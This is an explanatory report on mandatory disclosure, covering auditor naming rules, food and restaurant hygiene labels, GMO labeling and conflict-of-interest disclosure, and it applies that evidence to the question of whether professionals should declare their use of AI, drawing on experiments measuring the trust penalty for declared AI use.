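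Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they often use discretionary accruals as a stand-in. These are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment and that a statistical model can't explain from the company's business. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them. In the British study, discretionary accruals fell by 0.041 relative to the controls. Typical differences between large American companies are about 0.09 on the same scale.

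Chan Li also worked on the American study with Cunningham. Their team first compared the same companies in the last year before Form AP and the first year after it, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Discretionary accruals fell and audit fees rose, which seemed to show that the rule had worked and that clients had paid for it. An earlier working paper had drawn roughly that conclusion from a similar comparison.

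The team then looked at two control groups for which the rule had changed little or nothing. Companies in the first had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted a recording or transcript online. Companies in the second had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect. On eight of nine measures of audit quality, the companies with newly named partners changed no differently from these controls. On the ninth, their earnings began to reflect bad news sooner. Their fees rose about 4% relative to the first group but not the second.

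Although a null result can mean that a study was too small, an effect as large as the British one is unlikely here, because the 95% confidence interval for discretionary accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014.

Cunningham and her colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the countries. One is that British partners sign the report, whereas an American firm enters the partner's name on a regulator's website weeks later, so the American rule loses any effect that comes from the act of signing. The other is that American partners had less room to improve, because they already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits than partners in the UK, which prohibits class actions. The data can't separate the two explanations.

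A signature alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve audits, because a 2014 study of a similar Dutch rule found no substantial change in audit quality. The British result is also in dispute. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and found that earnings manipulation increased after the British rule. If the choice of comparison group can reverse the result, the case that signatures greatly improved British audits is weak.

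### What investors did with the names

At first, American investors seemed to ignore the new forms. Marcus Doxey and three colleagues found no spikes in trading when firms filed them (*Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). This was true even when the form named a partner with a past client that had corrected its accounts, or showed that another firm had done an unusually large part of the audit.

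A later study found a use for the names. Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), examined what happens when a company announces that its past accounts were wrong. Shares in the same partner's other clients did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the announcement. For a client worth $1 billion, that is $8.6 million. The drop was larger when the errors were more severe, and more noticeable among smaller, riskier clients. (Aobdia advises the PCAOB, though the finding could as easily have gone against the board.)

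Both results can be true. A partner's name means little to investors until the partner has a public record. After that, a form filed years earlier lets investors connect a new error to the partner's other work. A study that covered only the first year of an AI disclosure rule could therefore miss the rule's main benefit.

Investors also draw conclusions when a firm withholds names. In 2017 it emerged that staff at the accounting firm KPMG had used confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG did not name those involved. Abbott, Barber and colleagues (2023), in *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?*, found that investors could not tell which partners had left over the scandal and which had changed clients in a routine rotation. KPMG's overall reputation held up, but clients that had a new partner suffered, whatever the reason for the change. Investors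 treated the silence as bad news, as unraveling predicts, but KPMG still did not release the names, and some clients unconnected to the scandal were harmed.

### When another firm did part of the work

An outside firm that does part of an audit resembles AI more closely than a partner does, since the lead auditor relies on its work and takes responsibility for the result. Dee, Zhang and Lulseged (2020) summarize their research from before Form AP in *Audit Quality and Disclosures of Less-Experienced Participating Audit Firms in PCAOB Filings*. Share prices fell when investors learned that less experienced firms had taken part, and the quality of reported earnings was lower. The sample had only 149 companies, and the older disclosure rules used to select it identified small audit firms that had done more than a fifth of an audit.

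Form AP made a broader test possible. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *The use and characteristics of component auditors*, found that 37.6% of 3,675 American companies had at least one foreign firm working on their audit. These companies were no more likely than others to correct their accounts later, but among them, a correction was more likely when the foreign firms had done a larger share of the hours. Monsanto and Microsoft each had five foreign firms on their audits, but Monsanto's did between 20% and 45% of the work, while Microsoft's together did less than 10%.

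Even the share of hours was linked to problems mainly among firms with few qualified accountants or little experience in the client's industry, and in countries with low English proficiency or a large time difference from the lead auditor. Competent firms could overcome the language and time-zone barriers. Companies with a lot of foreign work are also more complicated to audit, which may account for some of the problems, although the researchers controlled for several measures of complexity.

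Investors would therefore have learned almost nothing about the risk of error from a form with only the words "other firms took part", and a bare "AI used" label has much the same problem. The findings on competence suggest that a fuller disclosure should also cover how well the AI suited its task.

### Describing the hardest part of the audit

The PCAOB also began requiring auditors to write about the audit itself. Audit reports have had to describe "critical audit matters" since 2019 for the largest companies and since the end of 2020 for most others. These are issues that the auditor raised with the company's audit committee, that concern important items in the accounts, and that required especially difficult judgment.

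Auditors soon reported fewer critical audit matters. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) reports that the average for the largest companies fell from 1.69 per report in the first year to 1.43 in the third. For smaller companies, it fell from 1.23 to 1.12. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one, so many auditors seem to be settling near the minimum.

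The board's staff found no evidence that investors, on average, reacted to the descriptions. They also surveyed 53 investors. Of these, 57% had seen a description, and only 40% thought the descriptions were tailored to the particular audit. Several asked for less generic language. The survey was small and didn't measure how similar the texts were, but it suggests that standard wording had become common within three years.

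The rule had more effect on companies than on auditors. At most 3% of the partners surveyed had changed their audit procedures because of it, but about a quarter said their client had changed its disclosures. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters* (2023), Burke, Hoitash and colleagues also found that companies rewrote the footnotes auditors would refer to. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, investors in that study reacted negatively to matters they had not expected and did not react to the others.

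There is some contrary evidence. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) found that companies with longer descriptions had more volatile share prices, and raised the possibility that investors mistake length for risk. But companies that are hard to audit may be riskier anyway, and the sample extends into the first months of the pandemic. In Britain, which introduced longer audit reports earlier, *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* found that financial reporting improved without a significant rise in audit fees.

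Standard wording would be harder to spot in a tax opinion than in an audit report. An analyst who reads fifty audit reports will notice that they all contain the same paragraph, but a company owner who reads one tax opinion can't tell whether "AI assisted our research and we reviewed all output" describes this job or appears in every letter the firm sends.

### What regulators now say about AI in audits

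The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has given auditors the most specific advice. In 2025 it set out the records it expected firms to keep when they develop AI tools, as Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. In March 2026 it published guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls this the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

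The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four ways to gain confidence in what a tool produces: careful design, certification of the tool, staff training and governance, and human review. Firms decide how much of each to do. All four happen inside the firm, and none involves telling the client that it used AI. The firm and the partner responsible remain fully accountable however much of the work they automate, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*. It adds that the FRC was not responding to audit failures it had found, so the guidance describes good practice and is not evidence that firms monitor their tools well.

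The American board is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it asked the public whether growing use of AI called for new audit standards, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* (2026). In a second consultation in June, it listed data and technology among possible topics for new standards or research. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), the audit firms' trade body, supported research on technology but opposed any new rulemaking on critical audit matters.

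Form AP has no field for software, and its measure, a firm's share of audit hours, would be a poor way to measure AI's contribution. If a firm in Brazil spends 600 hours of a 10,000-hour audit reading leases, the form names the firm because it did 6% of the work. If the lead auditor instead has an AI system read the leases, and its own staff spend 40 hours checking the results, the form shows nothing. Investors would therefore learn less about how an audit was done as auditors used more AI.

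### Naming the tool or the person answerable

The audit evidence gives some support to naming the person responsible, mainly because investors can look up that person's other work. This helps only if mistakes are corrected publicly, and mistakes in tax opinions seldom are. A company owner who gets a tax opinion knows who signed it but can't find out whether the same adviser got others wrong.

A tool's name does less to distinguish advisers, since thousands of them may use the same few systems. It could matter more after someone discovers a fault. If a developer learned that one version of its research tool had been inventing rulings for two months, every client whose opinion relied on that version would want to know. To make that possible, the adviser would need a record of which version was used for each opinion, and the developer would need to be required to announce the fault. If the adviser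 also had to search those records and contact affected clients, the opinions would not need labels beforehand.

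## What food, restaurant and conflict-of-interest labels did

Shoppers and diners are more like the company owner with a tax opinion than professional investors are, because they buy for themselves and rarely study what they buy. Compulsory labels on food and restaurants are therefore a better test of whether ordinary people draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and of whether a label changes what producers do.

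### Salad dressing and the missing label

Until the 1990s, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition information on most products. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made this information compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared sales of salad dressings before and after the change, using labels and supermarket checkout data.

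Before the law required nutrition labels, every low-fat dressing had one, while most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Voluntary labeling had started with the lowest-fat dressings, as the theory predicts, but it stopped while the unlabeled ones still varied widely in fat. Once labels were mandatory, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Voluntary labeling fell short even though conditions for it were nearly ideal, since a company knows how much fat is in its dressing, a laboratory can check the figure, and printing it costs little.

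This doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose three unlabeled dressings contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat, and shoppers correctly assume an average of 14. When the labels appear, the 18-gram dressing loses customers even though the shoppers' estimate of the average was right. To find out whether people are too trusting when information isn't disclosed, a researcher has to know what they assume.

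Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied disclosure in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a secret number and can show it to the other player or withhold it, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers. Senders anticipated this mistake and exploited it. Their predictions of the receivers' guesses were accurate on average and strongly affected how much they withheld.

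The receivers made their mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learns the hidden number after every round can become suspicious, but a company owner who buys one tax opinion may never find out what the adviser left out. Receivers in the game also knew that the sender had a number, whereas many clients don't know there is anything to disclose. Real clients are therefore probably less suspicious of silence than the players were.

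Food labels also affected producers. *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, by the economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff for the US Department of Agriculture, notes that a compulsory label may at first change what manufacturers make more than what shoppers buy. A company that has to disclose a high salt content, for example, has a reason to lower it, which benefits even shoppers who never read the label. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* cites several studies in which products became more nutritious after disclosure, but it found that large firms were better able to respond. Changing about 250,000 labels cost the industry $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Progressive Grocer's *Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition*. That is roughly $5,600 to $9,200 per label, which a small brand has to recover from far fewer sales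 than a large one.

### Grade cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to post their health inspection grades in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the best-known evaluation of restaurant hygiene grade cards, combined inspection records with confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

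Scores could have risen because inspectors became lenient once a grade affected a restaurant's income. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control, and found that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They also found that hygiene improved almost as much in cities within the county that had not yet chosen to adopt the rule, where restaurants received a card but did not have to show it. Jin and Leslie warned that these restaurants may have expected the rule to reach them soon, as it reached most of them within a year.

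Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading, and officials often cited the hospital result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result did not hold up. Just before the cards appeared, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators mainly blamed on contaminated eggs from a single ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell throughout the region. In 1998 reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles, and from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

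Ho and his colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, but the method still produced "effects" about as large as in Los Angeles. The original analysis had also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend. When Ho's team dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the south, the benefit disappeared.

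In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie reported that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have reduced illness in nearby counties. The egg outbreak is a simpler explanation, because theirs requires the cards to have reduced illness at least as much in Orange County, which had no cards, as in Los Angeles.

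This doesn't show that the cards failed to make food safer. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for foodborne illness, so the figures vary widely from year to year, and Ho and colleagues conclude that sounder research designs could miss even a substantial benefit. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, but the hospital data were the main evidence that scores had improved because kitchens were cleaner rather than because inspectors were more lenient. Lenient grading is a real possibility, since the Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York.

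If a professional body graded how well firms check AI output, clients would probably respond to the grades. But it might take many years to show that the firms' tax opinions had become more accurate, because serious errors in them are rarer than foodborne illness and take longer to discover.

### A label about how something was made

Fat content and hygiene scores measure qualities that most buyers judge the same way, whereas "Made with AI" describes how something was produced. The closest older parallel is the label on genetically engineered food. Many people want to know whether their food is genetically engineered, even though it may be indistinguishable from ordinary food and most scientists consider it safe.

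Polls between 2013 and 2015 found that about 90% of Americans supported labeling genetically modified food, according to *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!*. Campaigners tried to turn that support into state laws, and food companies spent heavily to stop them. Ballotpedia's *The Tuesday Count* (2013) reported that opponents of a 2013 ballot measure in Washington State raised nearly $22 million, a state record. The following year, opponents spent more than $36 million against measures in Colorado and Oregon, while supporters raised $895,000 in Colorado and $8 million in Oregon. Natural Products Insider (2014) reported that about two-thirds of Colorado voters rejected the measure, and that Oregon's was too close to call the next morning.

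The Grocery Manufacturers Association, whose members included PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola, concealed that $14 million in Washington's GMO-labeling campaign came from its members, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Its stated purpose was to "shield individual companies from public disclosure and possible criticism." The state's highest court upheld an $18 million penalty, and the association, by then renamed, settled for $9 million, as Peninsula Daily News reported in *Trade group settles GMO-labeling case for $9 million*.

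The spending shows that companies expected the label to hurt them, but they may have been wrong. A Vermont labeling law made it possible to test this. The legislature passed the law in 2014 without a ballot campaign, and from July 1, 2016, packages had to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering." A federal law overrode Vermont's within the month, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

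Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country. They concluded that the labels had reduced opposition by 19%. The average answers, on a scale from 1 (most favorable) to 5 (least favorable), were:

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
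| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The two columns come from different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed genetically modified food, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that it was a health hazard. Comparing changes over time removes any constant difference between the questions, but the result still depends heavily on the method. The 19% figure comes from a model that gives Vermont its own trend. Opposition there had been rising, so the model assumes it would have kept rising without the labels. A simpler comparison of before-and-after averages gives a fall of 0.28 points, less than half as much.

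Even the smaller fall depends on an unusually high reading in March 2016. Between March 2014 and March 2017, opposition barely changed in Vermont, and concern did not change elsewhere. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the label did not cause alarm, but weak evidence that it made people more favorable.

### Whether a process label informs or alarms

Many scientific organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed compulsory labels on genetically modified food, mainly because they worried that shoppers would take the label as a sign of danger. People may reason that the government would not require a label on something harmless. *The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* offers this explanation for the negative attitudes it found among Chinese farmers. If people do reason this way, the label misinforms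 them even though it is accurate.

Supporters of the label reply that people can care about a process for reasons other than safety, such as its effect on the environment or on farmers. They also argue that hiding a process makes it look more sinister than disclosing it does. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control. Lusk told Purdue University's Brian Wallheimer that a shopper who sees the label on a brand they already trust might decide the ingredients are fine.

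Evidence that GMO labels alarm consumers comes mainly from studies that ask people what they would pay. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* notes that most of these studies find people would pay significantly less for modified food, although there is no scientific evidence that it harms health. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students disliked modified food, but the labels did not change which foods they chose. People may not think about a label when buying lunch, as they must when asked to put a price on it. In *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, participants reacted better to labels that used the word "design" than to ones that referred to engineering or science, but no wording overcame their general preference for unmodified food.

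A plain process label probably alarms people less than its opponents fear, at least when shoppers see it every day on familiar brands. But a label that people ignore does little good. The best justification for a process label is that it helps the minority who care about the process act on that preference. An AI disclosure would likewise help a client who doesn't want an outside AI system to handle confidential papers, but not one who wants to know whether the opinion is right.

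Process labels also become less useful as the process spreads. Under the federal rules that replaced Vermont's, the USDA exempted highly refined ingredients if no modified genetic material could be detected in them. In October 2025 an appeals court ruled that undetectable material is not the same as absent material (Hightower, 2026, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food standard*). The court also rejected the provisions that let companies disclose through a scannable code or similar electronic means. A judge has since given the USDA until January 1, 2028, to rewrite the rules. *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports an estimate that most American food products will then carry the label. Shoppers will learn little from it, and more from the rarer "non-GMO" claim on the remaining products.

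The court's reasoning also applies to AI. A laboratory may be unable to tell that sugar came from a modified beet, just as a reader may be unable to tell that AI found the rulings cited in a tax opinion. A rule about how something was made therefore has to rely on records from earlier in the process. Food companies can trace a shipment of sugar back to its supplier, and an outside certifier can inspect the paperwork. An adviser who didn't use AI has no equivalent supplier who can confirm that.

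### When admitting a conflict makes advice worse

Doctors, researchers and financial advisers often have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a payment from a drug company, so that people can take their advice with more caution. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this works. Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

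Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have given a warning may feel free to mislead because the other person can no longer claim to have been deceived. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser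 or when people could decide in private.

Other experiments have found limits to the 2005 result. The advisers in that study could not refuse the payment. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict, a disclosure requirement led more of them to avoid it, which let them declare that they had none. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when investors could punish a biased adviser. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosure made no significant difference to advisers or the people they advised. A randomized trial at a medical journal, published in 2019, found that showing reviewers the authors' declared conflicts did not change how they rated the papers. Disclosure can backfire, but it doesn't always, and it often has no effect.

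Conflict-of-interest disclosure seems to work best by discouraging the conflict itself, and poorly as a warning to the reader. Disclosing AI use is different because an adviser gains nothing from a wrong citation, so the motive to exaggerate shouldn't carry over. But an adviser who has written "AI assisted with this opinion" may still feel excused, as if checking the rulings were now partly the client's job. A client who reads the line may also feel pressure not to ask whether anyone checked, for fear of insulting the adviser. Requiring the adviser to state who checked the rulings would address both problems.

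### What makes a label work

According to a UCLA news story, Leslie attributed the success of the Los Angeles cards to their simplicity and to diners seeing them before deciding whether to go in. Placement also mattered in San Francisco, which already published its hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city and the review site Yelp in which posting the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

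The alert resembles the rule described earlier that would require firms to disclose only bad news, such as an AI draft that nobody had checked. A client would need to see that warning before paying for the opinion and relying on it. Firms could more easily add a line about AI to the small print of every engagement letter, but it would be much easier for clients to ignore.

A label also has to let people compare businesses. Every Los Angeles restaurant received a grade card in the same format, so a missing card was informative. Where restaurants could choose whether to post their grades, *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A restaurants tended not to, apparently because they thought their reputations were enough, while the weaker A restaurants and the better Bs advertised theirs. A diner who assumed the worst about every restaurant without a posted grade would have avoided some of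 the best ones. Well-known law firms may likewise say nothing about how they check AI output.

Comparison is harder when clients want different things. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie gave the example of health insurance plans. Some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to everyone, and insurers might try to raise their grades instead of offering what suits their members. Clients similarly disagree about AI, but they agree that somebody should have read the cited rulings, so checking is a better subject for a standard label than AI use.

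Finally, somebody other than the seller has to verify the label. Laboratories can measure fat, and county inspectors score kitchens, although the inspectors' leniency and inconsistency show that verification also needs supervision. Los Angeles County was already inspecting every restaurant when it introduced its grade cards. New York City allocated $3.2 million to implement its grades, raising its food safety program's budget by about 19%. Most tax opinions are never inspected, so a similar label for professional work would require funding for inspectors as well as for the label itself.

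## Experiments on how people treat declared AI use

Users gain by hiding AI use only if recipients would think less of them, or of their work, after learning about it. The two-type example set this disclosure penalty at $200 for convenience. Researchers have measured it by showing people the same work, or the same person, with and without a statement about AI. Most researchers find a penalty, but its size depends on the task, who is judging and the statement's content.

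### How much trust a declaration costs

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, run by business professors Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed its output, did not prevent the drop.

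In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse where the managing director had just sent a colleague a dismissal letter. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Those who knew about ChatGPT trusted the director less, by 0.46 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in that group trusted the director less than about two-thirds of the other group did.

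How people react to an AI-written dismissal letter is a poor guide to how they would react to an AI-written tax opinion, because the reader of a dismissal letter wants to feel that somebody took trouble over it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticized AI use far less for writing code or organizing schedules than for social tasks, where they took it as a sign that the user didn't care. But when 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), those who believed that a colleague had written it with AI rated the colleague's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

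Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary one at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. In another, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, so they were reacting to the use of AI and not just to someone needing help.

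In the two remaining experiments, the penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In one, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-user, while frequent users tended to choose the daily user. In the other, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. For the digital tasks, the penalty disappeared, and people thought AI users were slightly better suited to the job.

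Patients seem less forgiving. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports an experiment from January 2025 in which 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 if the advertisement didn't mention AI. It fell to 3.32 if the advertisement said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. These drops are 0.28 to 0.41 standard deviations. The three uses did not differ significantly, so people seem to have reacted mostly to the mention of AI and much less to what it did. Results like these give American physicians a reason for ranking disclosure to patients last in the American Medical Association's survey.

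### Paying to punish AI users

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* tested whether 491 British people would spend their own money, rather than just give a low rating, to punish workers for using AI. The workers had counted emojis in five grids and earned a £1 bonus for getting every grid right. Some of them could look up an AI system's answer for any grid. Each participant then received 40 pence and could spend it to shrink a worker's bonus, with each penny spent destroying five pence. Participants gained nothing by doing so.

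Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who never had access to AI. For workers who had access, the amount destroyed depended on how many grids they had used AI for. Participants saw the worker's actual use in half of these cases and only the worker's reported use in the other half.

| Grids solved with AI | Bonus destroyed, actual use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
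| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

The top row shows that participants distrusted people who denied using AI. They punished workers who said they had used none slightly more than workers who visibly had used none. The difference is statistically significant in the study's main model, but it amounts to less than two pence on a £1 bonus, so it does little to discourage lying. Workers who used AI for every grid lost 32 pence on average if they admitted it, but would have lost less than 12 pence if they had reported using none.

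Workers in this experiment had to report a number, so none could stay silent. The researchers point out that an explicit denial may attract more suspicion than silence, especially when it appears alongside other people's admissions. If so, an adviser who never mentions AI would do even better than the liar in the table.

### What managers could not detect

Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, ran the experiment closest to professional practice. Their participants were managers in legal, audit and advisory roles at a major consulting firm, attending a training session on generative AI. Two master's students with consulting experience acted as junior analysts. Without AI, they wrote four research briefs of the kind a firm sends to win a client. They then revised each one with ChatGPT 3.5, using 138 prompts in all, which produced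 an unaided and an AI-assisted version of each brief.

Ninety-two managers completed the survey. Each read both versions of one or two briefs, rated their quality from 1 to 7 and estimated how many hours they had taken. The survey identified which version involved ChatGPT in only one of the two classrooms.

| | Without disclosure (49 managers) | With disclosure (43 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| Believed AI helped with the AI-assisted version | 78% | 84% |
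| Believed AI helped with the unaided version | 73% | 44% |
| Quality of the AI-assisted version relative to the unaided one | 0.39 points higher | 0.17 points higher |
| Estimated hours for the AI-assisted version relative to the unaided one | about 8% more | about 27% fewer |

Without disclosure, the managers could not tell the versions apart. The difference between 78% and 73% could easily be due to chance. Before reading the briefs, managers in both rooms put the likelihood that the analysts would use ChatGPT at 45% on average. Afterwards, most managers in the room without disclosure suspected its use in both versions.

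Disclosure helped, but 44% of the managers who read an accurate statement that no AI was used still believed it had been. The managers didn't know the analysts and had no particular reason to trust them. People who don't use AI may therefore struggle to be believed even when somebody else vouches for them.

The quality ratings are harder to interpret. Managers who didn't know the source clearly preferred the AI-assisted versions. Managers who knew rated them only 0.17 points higher than the others, which could be chance. The experiment is too small to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the performance gain vanished with disclosure. The drop of 0.22 points between the two groups could also be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.58 to a rise of about 0.14.

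The evidence for an effect on perceived effort is much stronger. Managers who knew ChatGPT had been used thought the AI-assisted versions had taken about a quarter less time. Those versions had actually taken longer, because the analysts had written each brief by hand before revising it with ChatGPT. In a real firm, a manager who made this mistake might give the analyst more work for the same pay.

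When disclosure was not compulsory, managers who worried about false information and leaks of confidential data were much less willing to let analysts use AI. Compulsory disclosure almost eliminated that link, so the most worried managers no longer leaned strongly towards a ban. The average manager, though, was not significantly more willing to allow AI. The rule also gave analysts a reason not to use AI, or not to admit using it. Yang and colleagues suggest that firms combine disclosure with monitoring, an agreed way of sharing responsibility for errors, and pay that doesn't discount AI-assisted work.

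### Whether silence pays

Ober reports that trust in a person fell further when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Whether this difference is enough to persuade people to disclose depends on how likely they are to be exposed.

Suppose that an adviser's income from a client is proportional to the client's trust, and that declaring AI use reduces that trust by 20%, as it did for the graphic designers. Even if exposure destroyed the client's trust completely, the adviser would earn more on average by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure was at least 20%. If exposure only halved the client's trust, the chance would have to be at least 40%. Few tax opinions get nearly that much scrutiny. Fear of exposure deters hiding more strongly if the news reaches the adviser's other clients or a regulator adds a fine.

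The calculation assumes clients believe that advisers who don't mention AI didn't use it. If clients believed that three-quarters of silent advisers used AI, roughly as Yang's managers did, staying silent would spare an adviser only a quarter of the penalty, or 5%. About a 6% chance of losing everything would then be enough to deter advisers from hiding their AI use. But those managers were taking a course on AI and had just answered a question about it, so ordinary clients are probably less suspicious.

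### Saying more about what the AI did

Prajod and colleagues compared one-line and detailed disclosures of AI use in a news experiment. They recruited 40 readers and analyzed data from 34, because the other six had missed the disclosure in at least one session despite instructions to read it. Everyone started with a set of articles that had no disclosure. Then 16 readers saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones.

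At the end of each session, readers said whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet. They said yes in 50% of sessions without disclosure, 44% with a one-line disclosure and 28% with a detailed one. Trust scores on a questionnaire fell only for lifestyle articles with detailed disclosures, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, and stayed about the same for political articles. Yet 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed version. This preference doesn't necessarily conflict with the drop in subscriptions, since people often want to know a fact because it might change their minds.

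Disclosure also led readers to check more. They could use a token to see an article's source, and did so for 31% of articles without disclosure, 42% with a one-line disclosure and 46% with a detailed one. If disclosure is meant to make people look more closely at work that might be wrong, this increase matters more than the lost subscriptions. But the evidence is weak. Readers said they checked out of curiosity more often than distrust, and the session without disclosures always came first, so some of the increase may reflect practice with the tokens.

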